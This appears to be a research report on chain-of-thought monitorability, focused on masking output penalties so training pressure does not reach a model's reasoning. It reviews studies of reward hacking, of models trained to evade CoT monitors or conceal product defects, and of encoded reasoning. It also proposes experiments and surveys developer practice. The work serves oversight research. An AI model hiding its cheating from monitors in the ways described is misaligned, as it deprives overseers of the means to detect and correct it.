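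Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's final answer depends on its CoT. The researchers cut a CoT of T tokens off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full CoT:

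$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. CIR is close to 0 if the model is as sure of its answer at the start of the CoT as at the end, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the CoT. The researchers remove the answer wherever it appears in the CoT, then ask GPT-4o-mini what answer the reasoning leads to, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a CoT can pass without containing every step.

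Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it started reasoning. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the CoT shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the question. On the logic puzzle Futoshiki, Llama 3.2-3B's CoT became just "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

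To see whether the CoTs were helping, the researchers trained the model again on the same tasks but had it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, training without reasoning did about as well, averaging 5 percentage points higher in accuracy. On tasks where either measure had ended high, training with reasoning did better by about 18 points. The reasoning seems to have become uninformative mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it.

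On harder tasks, outcome rewards can instead raise CIR and SR. Both rose reliably on the Reasoning Gym tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. These results come from small models that hadn't already been trained as reasoning models, so the 19 declines are weak evidence of how often such declines occur in the largest models. They do show that rewarding the answer can't guarantee a useful CoT, even when there is no output penalty to mask.

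According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), training shapes a CoT to help with the task, not to inform a monitor. A monitor will therefore do well only if the information it needs is also useful for the task and the model writes it in a form the monitor can understand. Masking an output penalty removes one reason for the model to omit information but doesn't encourage it to include more.

Yu and colleagues found that a few examples of good reasoning could help. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and had o3-mini, a stronger model, write clear step-by-step solutions. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the answers. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Final accuracy also tended to improve with more examples. Imitation might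 be useful with full masking too, since it can teach a model to reason without sending any output reward to the CoT. However, the researchers didn't mask the reward during reinforcement learning.

They also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward. Either one generally improved both measures and left final accuracy about the same. But the SR reward requires a grader to read the CoT, so it puts direct pressure on the reasoning. This is less worrying than OpenAI's monitor reward, because the grader checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning looks innocent. It can still train the model to write for the grader, though. The CIR reward needs no grader, because the training code can calculate it from the model's own probabilities.

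Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, also reward a CoT for influencing the answer. Their method weakens the model's attention to the CoT, finds which tokens need that attention restored to make the correct answer likely again, and bases the extra reward on the result. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems, the average CoT became 44% shorter, while the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts fell only from 90.0% to 89.6%. They have not yet tested whether the remaining text describes the model's actual reasoning more accurately. They also warn that the reward may discourage text in which a model notices a mistake and changes course, which could be some of the most useful text for a monitor.

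## How far does masking reduce obfuscation, and how can that be tested?

The toy models suggest that split masking could protect a CoT completely, partly or hardly at all, depending on how much the CoT and the answer share. Only training runs can show which is closest to the truth. lukemarks and colleagues proposed split masking in the comments on their research note but had not tested it. The same group later published a test in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025). This report leaves out the results because the paper was not available to consult.

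Researchers with other aims have also kept rewards off reasoning tokens. Their experiments offer some evidence about how a mask affects the reasoning and task performance, but didn't test whether a monitor could still catch misbehaviour.

### Masked reasoning can still change

The closest comparison comes from a Google DeepMind paper. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small reasoning model, to argue about moral dilemmas, mostly taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared them in pairs, and the arguments it preferred earned more reward. In the main run, the reward updated only the answer tokens, which is full masking. In another run, it also updated the thinking.

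In the masked run, the thinking shrank from 392 words to 265, while the answers grew from 780 words to 1,078. The reward doesn't explain the shorter thinking, because responses with longer thinking tended to score higher. The only term that trained the thinking tokens directly was a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should have limited the change. The thinking most likely shrank because it shares weights with the answers. The reward could also have acted through the marker that ends the thinking, if the training code counted that marker as an answer token.

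Without the mask, the thinking grew by 47% and the answers by 17%, while the overlap between their vocabularies stayed about the same. In the masked run, this overlap fell by 35%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues consider the drop consistent with feedback spillover through shared weights, and warn that masking may disconnect a model's justification from its verdict. That would make it harder for a monitor to predict the answer from the thinking. However, word overlap is a crude measure, and it may have fallen partly because the masked run's thinking got shorter and its answers longer.

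The comparison has other weaknesses. Each run used a single random seed, and the unmasked run also extended a length penalty to the thinking, so masking wasn't the only difference between the runs. The model also had no misbehaviour to hide. The experiment is good evidence that a CoT can change a lot under full masking, but it doesn't show whether the CoT becomes less transparent.

The effects on other tests were mixed. On a benchmark that asks for the moral of a fable, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% with the mask, 2.1 points below the unmasked run. On posts asking for personal advice, the unmasked model accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often.

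*MCPDisCo* (2026) used masks in training Qwen3-4B as an agent that finds and uses software tools. One reward scored its reasoning on keywords and coherence, and another scored its tool calls and final answers. The masks applied each reward only to the tokens it scored. The paper points out that this doesn't make the two parts independent.

The researchers therefore added gradient surgery, which removes the opposing part of each reward's gradient when the two gradients partly oppose each other. The model completed 15 of 95 test tasks before training, 23 after training without the masks, 21 with masks but no surgery, and 25 with both, though differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

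They also measured the angle between the gradients for reasoning and for tool use, which stayed close to 90 degrees. This is only weak evidence that parametric spillover is small, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a model with billions of weights, and small effects can add up. The reasoning also had its own reward, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to it without one.

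### Six training conditions

A direct test needs a task where the model can cheat, a penalty for admitting it in the output, and a way to identify cheating that doesn't rely on what the model writes about it. Coding tasks with editable tests work well, since researchers can undo the model's edits to the tests and run the originals, as Baker and colleagues did.

The researchers would train one model with no penalty, a second with a penalty that updates all tokens, and a third with a penalty that updates only the answer tokens. They would repeat all three conditions with Mind and Face, starting both models from the same weights as the single model. The task reward would always update both the CoT and the answer.

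*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that training on the task reward alone sharply reduced a CoT monitor's accuracy in two environments, BigMath and Lean4. The CoTs read like genuine reasoning and included correct intermediate steps, but the outputs exploited a flaw in the task. The runs without a penalty matter because researchers who compared a masked run only with the untrained model would wrongly attribute a drop like this to the penalty.

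Each comparison in the table is with a run of the same set-up that has no penalty.

| Set-up | Tokens that the penalty updates | What a drop in CoT detection measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model | CoT and answer | All spillover from the penalty |
| One model | Answer only | Spillover that the mask doesn't stop, including through shared weights |
| Mind and Face | CoT and answer | Spillover without shared weights, mainly conditional |
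| Mind and Face | Answer only | Pressure that returns through the task reward or the context |

With a single model, part of the drop that remains after masking comes from pressure that returns through the task reward. The masked Mind and Face runs can be used to estimate that pressure without the effect of shared weights.

The design can also show whether the two measures work independently. In the earlier toy model, masking removed the same amount of pressure on the CoT, 0.15, whether or not the CoT and the answer shared a parameter. If masking helps much more with two models than with one in real runs, shared weights are probably cancelling much of its benefit. This comparison is less reliable when detection is close to zero, because a penalty can't reduce detection much further and equal detection rates may result from different amounts of pressure.

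Full masking needs a separate control run that has no penalty and in which the task reward also doesn't train the CoT. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of no longer training the CoT on the task.

Researchers could also try gradient surgery in the masked single-model runs. They would save some frank CoTs from before the penalty training, calculate the gradient that makes these CoTs more likely, and remove the part of each penalty update that makes the saved CoTs less likely. In the earlier example with three weights, the answer's gradient was (2, 1, 0), so a penalty of −1 pushes the weights along (−2, −1, 0), which makes the CoT with the gradient (1, 0, 3) less likely. Adding 0.2 × (1, 0, 3) changes the update to (−1.8, −1, 0.6), whose inner product with the CoT's gradient is zero. The correction is only accurate for small steps, and it may not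 protect CoTs that differ much from the saved ones.

### Measuring success

In every run, researchers need to measure how often the model succeeds at the task, how much penalty its answers still receive, and how often a monitor detects cheating from the CoT. A run does not count as a success if its CoT stays transparent because the model has learned very little.

This is a serious possibility with full masking, because models seem to learn much of a task through their reasoning tokens. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the opposite mask, training the reasoning but not the final answer. They trained without known solutions, rewarding answers that agreed with the model's other attempts, and used the mask to stop the model from simply repeating a popular answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 43.3%. Standard training with the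 correct answers reached 43.9%, so the model could learn almost as much without direct training on the answer tokens.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AnchorCredit*, where they trained a model to predict a product's weight, dimensions and foldability. They first gave each predicted value credit for its own accuracy instead of the accuracy of the whole response. The error on weight was 30.8%, almost the same as the 30.9% for plain GRPO. When they gave the more specific credit to the relevant sentences of reasoning instead, the error fell to 25.3%. Neither experiment tested full masking, but both suggest that it would hurt performance on tasks where the model has to learn to reason.

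Researchers should count honest solutions and successful cheats separately. If they recorded only the pass rate, they couldn't tell whether a model with a lower score had become less capable or had stopped cheating.

The penalty on the answers matters because a mask can slow down training. In the toy model where one parameter controls both the CoT and the answers, 29% of an unmasked run's CoTs are frank by the time only 25% of its answers mention the cheating. After the same number of steps, 38% of a masked run's CoTs are frank, so the mask appears to help. But 35% of the masked run's answers still mention the cheating, and with more training that run reaches the same point as the unmasked one.

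A fair test compares runs when their answers receive the same average penalty, not just after the same number of steps. The simplest way is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot CoT detection against the answer penalty. If the masked and unmasked runs follow the same curve, masking has only delayed the drop in detection.

The monitor should see the reasoning without the final answer, and the judge of the answers should see the answer without the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes this arrangement, with a separate call to a judge model for each part. Penalty training removes admissions from the answers, so a monitor that read both parts might do worse even if the CoT hadn't changed. The paper also uses the judge's verdicts to determine the training reward, but in a test of masking, the monitor's verdicts should not affect training at all, because that would put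 direct pressure on the CoT.

The monitor also has to follow the meaning of the CoT, since a model may only swap one phrase for another, as one did in the research note. Researchers should compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, for instance when the monitor flags 5% of honest responses, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every case of cheating.

### The share of lost detection that masking recovers

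A single number can summarize how much masking helps. Let D_none be the share of cheating responses that the monitor detects after training without a penalty, D_unmasked the share after training with a penalty on all tokens, and D_masked the share when the penalty updates only the answer tokens. The recovered share is

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{D_{\text{masked}} - D_{\text{unmasked}}}{D_{\text{none}} - D_{\text{unmasked}}}$$

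Suppose the monitor detects 90% of cheating without a penalty, 10% with an unmasked penalty and 50% with a masked one. The unmasked penalty lowered detection by 80 percentage points and masking recovered 40 of them, so the recovered share is 50%. A share of 0% would mean that masking made no difference, and 100% that detection was as good as without the penalty. A negative share would mean that masking made detection worse.

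The recovered share should always appear next to the three detection rates. In the example, masking recovers half of the loss, but the monitor still misses half of the cheating. The share would also be 50% if the rates were 90%, 86% and 88%, where masking raises detection by only 2 points. When the unmasked penalty lowers detection so little, small random differences can change the share a lot.

The rate of cheating matters too. If a model cheats on 80% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, 8% of all responses contain undetected cheating. If a masked model cheats on 10% of tasks and the monitor catches half, 5% do. By that measure the masked model is safer, even though its CoT is a worse guide to its cheating.

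### Seeds, run length and tasks

Results from a few runs could be misleading, since reinforcement learning can turn out differently with another random seed, as it did in the Mind and Face runs. In the hypothetical example, suppose detection has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs in each condition. With five runs per condition, the standard error of the recovered share would be about 14 percentage points, giving a 95% interval from roughly 23% to 77%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 20 runs per condition. Testing more responses from the same five runs wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs. Since 20 runs per condition would take a lot of compute for a large model, it makes sense to start with small models, even though their results may not carry over to larger ones.

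Short runs could make masking look more effective than it is. In the research note, the CoT revealed less about the cheating after 40,000 episodes than after 10,000, and a masked CoT might also become less revealing late in training. Researchers should keep training for some time after the answer penalty stops falling, and train the no-penalty runs for just as long.

Researchers should also test the models on tasks outside the training set, because a model that learns to leave cheating out of its reasoning on one task may do the same on others. They could set up four kinds of task that allow cheating, train on three, and measure detection on the fourth, then repeat this with each kind left out in turn. Masking may do better or worse on the new tasks than on the familiar ones, so researchers should calculate the recovered share separately for each.

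Finally, some of the tasks should be ones where the model has to reason in writing to cheat. Researchers could adapt the terminal task by encrypting the answer with a cipher that takes several steps to undo, and letting the model read files but not run its own code. To check that the model needs its CoT, they could make it respond without one. If it can no longer cheat successfully, the written reasoning was probably necessary.

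On such a task, even an unmasked penalty might hardly reduce detection, because the model would have to keep writing out the steps, so masking would have almost no lost detection to recover. If detection fell sharply while the model still cheated successfully, the model might have learned to encode the steps, or to do them without writing them down. Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing the model without a CoT again after training. If it failed, the CoT would still contain the reasoning in a form the monitor could not read, and testing whether masking prevents this would be especially important.

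## When is masking worth using, and what do developers do now?

Masking complicates the training code and can slow training, so it is worth using only if someone will read the CoT and an output penalty would otherwise make it less informative. Whether a penalty does this depends on what it punishes and on how much the task needs open reasoning.

### Which penalties threaten the reasoning

Suppose again that a share p of a model's CoTs are frank and the rest are silent. Let ΔQ_task be the average task reward after frank CoTs minus the average after silent ones, and let ΔQ_pen be the same difference for the output penalty. Without a mask, the gradient on the CoT logit is

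$$p(1-p)\,\big(\Delta Q_{\text{task}} + \Delta Q_{\text{pen}}\big)$$

Split masking removes ΔQ_pen. How much that helps depends on the size and sign of both differences.

If the penalty punishes admissions of cheating, ΔQ_pen is usually negative, because frank CoTs tend to lead to franker answers. The task reward can favour frank CoTs, though. Suppose a cheat takes several steps to work out, and the model succeeds 90% of the time after writing them down but 40% otherwise, so ΔQ_task is +0.5. If answers admit the cheating 80% of the time after frank CoTs and 20% after silent ones, a 1-point penalty makes ΔQ_pen −0.6, and training slowly favours silence. With a penalty below about 0.83 points, training would favour frank CoTs even without a mask. In the research note's terminal task, the cheating took almost no thought, so ΔQ_task was probably close to zero and even a small penalty could make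 training favour silence. The mask is therefore most useful when the model can do the task with or without reasoning openly.

Many output penalties are unrelated to how openly the CoT states the model's reasoning. For example, a penalty for too many bullet points in the answer should apply about equally whether the CoT discloses that reasoning or leaves it out. The penalty might still change the CoT's style through shared weights, but a monitor would probably lose little useful information.

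Masking would remove the benefit that some output penalties have for the CoT. In Young's multiple-choice tests, answers mentioned the misleading hint 33 percentage points more often when the CoT also mentioned it. If a developer deducted one point from answers that left the hint out, ΔQ_pen would be +0.33, so unmasked training would favour CoTs that mention the hint.

A developer can estimate ΔQ_pen by sampling answers after saved CoTs, but an estimate from one task may miss damage on other tasks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which training on outputs produced obfuscation that spread to tasks the model had not trained on. Even a penalty on a task with no way to cheat could do harm if the model learns a general habit of leaving things out.

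The choice between split and full masking also depends on how the task reward affects the CoT. In some of the experiments described earlier, the task reward made CoTs less informative, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with verifiable rewards can make models easier to monitor. It links the gain partly to the model settling on a narrower set of reasoning patterns. Very hard training tasks brought almost no gain compared with medium ones, and allowing longer responses during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance. *Learning to Be Monitored* adds that such improvements depend strongly on the mix of training data. Full masking loses this possible benefit and stops the task reward from teaching reasoning, so split masking looks like the better default wherever the developer can separate the two rewards.

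### What developers disclose

Developers disclose more about their graders' inputs than about which tokens they apply the rewards to. DeepSeek is unusual in reporting both for R1. One of its reward models took the CoT as input, and DeepSeek applied the combined reward to every token.

The Chinese company MiniMax went further with its M1 model, training the CoT against a reward model that turned out to favour long reasoning. M1 exploited this by writing more, so MiniMax had to repeatedly detect the problem and recalibrate the reward model during training.

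In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Because this is a recommendation, it doesn't show that every past run followed the practice. It also doesn't specify whether a reward for the answer updates the reasoning.

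Developers can easily break a rule like this by accident. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research documented Anthropic's mistakes with chain-of-thought (CoT) training in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on CoT monitorability in its risk report, so protecting monitorability was not a top priority, and that the incidents aren't representative of the company's safety work in general. Such a mistake would matter more for OpenAI, which calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

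| Developer | Disclosure | What the grader reads | Which tokens the reward updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1) | Helpfulness judged from the summary, harmlessness from the whole response | Stated | All tokens, through GRPO |
| MiniMax (M1) | CoT trained against a reward model | The CoT as well | Includes the CoT |
| OpenAI | Automated graders should not see the CoT | Stated as a guideline | Not stated |
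| Anthropic | Accidental training against the CoT | The CoT, by mistake | Includes the CoT |
| Alibaba (Qwen3), Zhipu (GLM-4.5), Nvidia (Llama Nemotron), Moonshot (Kimi K2) | Several training stages, with few details on the CoT | Unclear for preference training | Not stated |

None of these disclosures mentions a mask that keeps an answer's reward off the reasoning, though a developer could be using one without saying so. Google DeepMind researchers used full masking in the moral-dilemma experiment described earlier, but they were studying a small model, not describing how the company trains its products. The open-weight models in the table date from 2025, and their makers may have changed their methods since.

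Fine-tuning can also let judgments of the answer affect the CoT. Many developers collect a model's responses, discard the bad ones, and fine-tune the model to imitate the rest. If the filter checks only the answer, this has the same effect as applying a reward of 1 to all tokens in each response it keeps and 0 to all tokens in each one it discards. Suppose 100 responses pass the tests by cheating, and half of them have CoTs that openly mention it. If 40% of the answers after these frank CoTs and 90% of those after silent ones don't admit the cheating, an answer-only filter that removes admissions keeps 20 responses with frank CoTs and 45 with silent ones. The share of frank CoTs in the training data falls from 50% to 31%.

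A mask in the reinforcement learning code does not stop the CoT from being shaped by fine-tuning data that was filtered for the answer's appearance. To prevent that, the developer would have to use a similar mask in fine-tuning, training on the CoT of every response that did the task but on the answer only if it also passed the appearance filter. Some developers also filter the reasoning directly. DeepSeek removed CoTs with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and Alibaba removed those that showed guesswork or contradicted the answer. These filters are mostly meant to improve readability, but a filter that removed suspicious reasoning while keeping suspicious actions would teach a model to cheat without revealing it in the CoT.

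### Changes that a mask doesn't prevent

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data on monitorability. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a CoT and how well it can control its CoT. Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without a CoT, and some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could both increase control over the CoT. The researchers call the two measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their CoTs.

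This is more worrying than OpenAI's earlier findings. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Both findings can be right, because the earlier work measured how well monitors predicted behaviour and the later work measured abilities that could make monitoring fail. Masking could help with the reinforcement learning part if output penalties cause some of the increase in control, which nobody has shown, but it can't stop a better pretrained model from needing less written reasoning.

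Another possible cause is the KL penalty, which penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. When a model trained with a KL penalty exploited the flaws, its CoTs did not match what it went on to do, while the CoTs of a model trained without the penalty did.

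One plausible explanation is that the original model rarely planned to break the instruction, so CoTs containing such plans diverged more from its usual reasoning and received a larger KL penalty. The reward still favoured the cheating itself. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a developer could keep a KL penalty on the CoT to limit spillover, since the penalty may preserve the original model's innocent-sounding reasoning. But the comparison rests on two runs. Leaving the CoT out of the KL penalty isn't a sure remedy either, as a commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues points out.

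### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

If training has already damaged a model's CoT, or if the damage comes from something other than a reward on the answer, a developer might try to train the model to write informative CoTs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* does this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a CoT provides about the output beyond what the prompt provides. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. Earlier attempts to reward models for making a monitor more accurate produced only small and inconsistent gains.

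For each prompt, the model writes n responses, each with a CoT c_i and an output o_i. The training code then works out how likely each output would have been after every CoT in the group. The reward for response i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

where |o_i| is the number of output tokens. Suppose there are four responses and the output is a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four CoTs made the token equally likely, the reward would be 0, since it wouldn't matter which CoT the model had written. The code caps the reward so that CoTs which already score well gain nothing from scoring even better, which directs the training at the least informative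 ones.

A model could earn this reward by inventing a code. It might begin its CoT with "Okay" before every honest solution and "Let me think" before every cheat. The opening would then predict the output, but a monitor wouldn't know what it meant. To discourage this, the method penalizes the model if its outputs after a given CoT differ too much from those the original model would have written after the same CoT. The model can't easily give a CoT a new meaning if it has to keep responding to it much as the original model would.

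The method also uses masks. The information reward updates only the CoT tokens, and the penalty for changed outputs updates only the output tokens. These masks are not meant to keep training pressure off the reasoning. The penalty is needed because the two parts share weights, so training the CoT can change the outputs that follow a given CoT. This is parametric spillover in the opposite direction, from the CoT to the answer, and it would not occur if separate models wrote the two parts.

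They tested the method on three models with degraded CoTs. The least degraded was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that they had trained to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and understandable its CoTs were. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the brevity training had lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss, or less than 0.2 points, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

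The damage to the other two models was much worse. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a CoT monitor. It often wrote code that failed hidden tests. The other was a version of GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-support agent. It had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects, and had then trained on others that described a CoT monitor and the threat of being shut down if caught. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward acted on the CoT, so a mask would have had nothing to block.

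| | Coding model: before | Coding model: after | Support model: before | Support model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that misbehave | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Responses with undetected misbehaviour | about 85% | about 17% | about 34% | about 2% |

The last row can be calculated from the two above it. For the support model, misbehaviour means denying a defect, and the percentages cover only conversations about a defective product. According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability. That seems right for the support model, but the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the coding model's remaining cheats.

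Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. The coding model's rate of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The researchers swapped CoTs between the old and new versions of the model and found that the new version did better mainly because it wrote CoTs that would also have led the old version to correct code. A model can score better either by describing its cheating more openly or by switching to reasoning that leads to honest work, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

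Without the penalty for changed outputs, the support model stopped denying defects altogether. The coding model cheated in only 10.7% of cases, but it solved just 20.7% of problems. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of its non-cheating responses, compared with 3.9% for the full method. The penalty therefore seems to help keep a model useful, although results without it varied a lot between runs.

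The researchers also tried the method on models they had not deliberately degraded. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on three sets of harmful requests, and had a monitor predict from part of the CoT whether the response would be safe. The accuracy of a monitor built on GPT-4.1-nano, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. Unsafe responses became rarer on two sets and slightly more common on the third, rising from 21.9% to 22.8%. In a separate experiment on ethical judgments, the CoTs became about twice as long, so more informative reasoning can require much more computation.

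A CoT can be informative about the output without being informative about misbehaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* treats what the monitor looks for as a property of the output, perhaps together with the prompt. A CoT that adds no information about the output can't add any about that property, so some mutual information between the CoT and the output is necessary. *Learning to Be Monitored* objects that it isn't sufficient. For example, a CoT that lists the variable names the model is about to use makes the exact code much easier to predict, and so earns a high reward, without revealing whether the code cheats.

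A different problem arises when a model cheats on every attempt at a task. The reward counts only what a CoT adds to the prompt, and the prompt alone is then enough to predict the cheating. A CoT that admits the cheating would be no more informative about whether the model cheats than one that doesn't mention it. The model in the terminal task cheated on nearly every attempt, so the method might have done little to make it admit that it was reading the stored answer. The method could still have rewarded CoTs for describing which command came next.

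Developers could combine masking with mutual information training. They could mask output penalties during reinforcement learning to avoid damaging the CoT, then use the information reward to repair damage from other causes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* presents its method as an addition to protecting CoTs from direct pressure. But the method does put direct pressure on the CoT, using the model's own probabilities instead of a grader, so a developer with a rule against training on CoTs would have to decide whether this breaks it. The researchers have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor, so for now avoiding the damage seems safer than relying on a later repair.

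### Masking doesn't stop the cheating

Masking an output penalty protects evidence about what a model does, but it does not train the model to behave better. If the task reward favours cheating, the model will go on cheating, and if the mask works, only the CoT will show it. Korbak and colleagues see this kind of gap between CoT and output as an opportunity for monitoring, because a CoT may contain things that training rewards the model for keeping out of its output, such as an intention to misbehave.

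The gap is useful only to people who can see the CoT. Suppose a model cheats on 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, and its answers disclose the cheating in 600 of those cases before training with a masked penalty but only 50 afterward. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating from the CoT misses 100 cases. A user who sees only the answers missed 400 cases before the training and misses 950 after it. The training has made the model less honest with its users, and the developer has to compensate by monitoring the model.

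OpenAI might be able to keep its models monitored. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools. It also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. If a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone can run the model without a monitor. For such a model, it would often be better not to penalize admissions. Few developers would punish honesty deliberately, but training with a reward model based on people's preferences may have that effect, and the developer should try to correct it before using a mask.

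To reduce the cheating itself, a developer has to change what the task reward favours. OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, recommend avoiding any reward for cheating during training, cleaning up training tasks using AI agents and human reviewers, and adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. They also call for live monitoring that can alert someone on call and automatically pause a run. A readable CoT helps because it can show how a model got around a test and therefore what needs fixing.

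A penalty for cheating should be masked differently from a penalty for admitting it. Suppose a program restores the original tests, as Baker and colleagues did, and deducts a point if the model's code fails them. The developer wants this penalty to reach the CoT, since a model that plans honest solutions will write more of them. If the penalty updated only the answer tokens, the model would have to learn to write honest code after planning to cheat in its CoT, which would make the CoT a worse guide to its behaviour. The program also checks only the code, so it penalizes the same cheat equally whether or not the model discussed it in the CoT.
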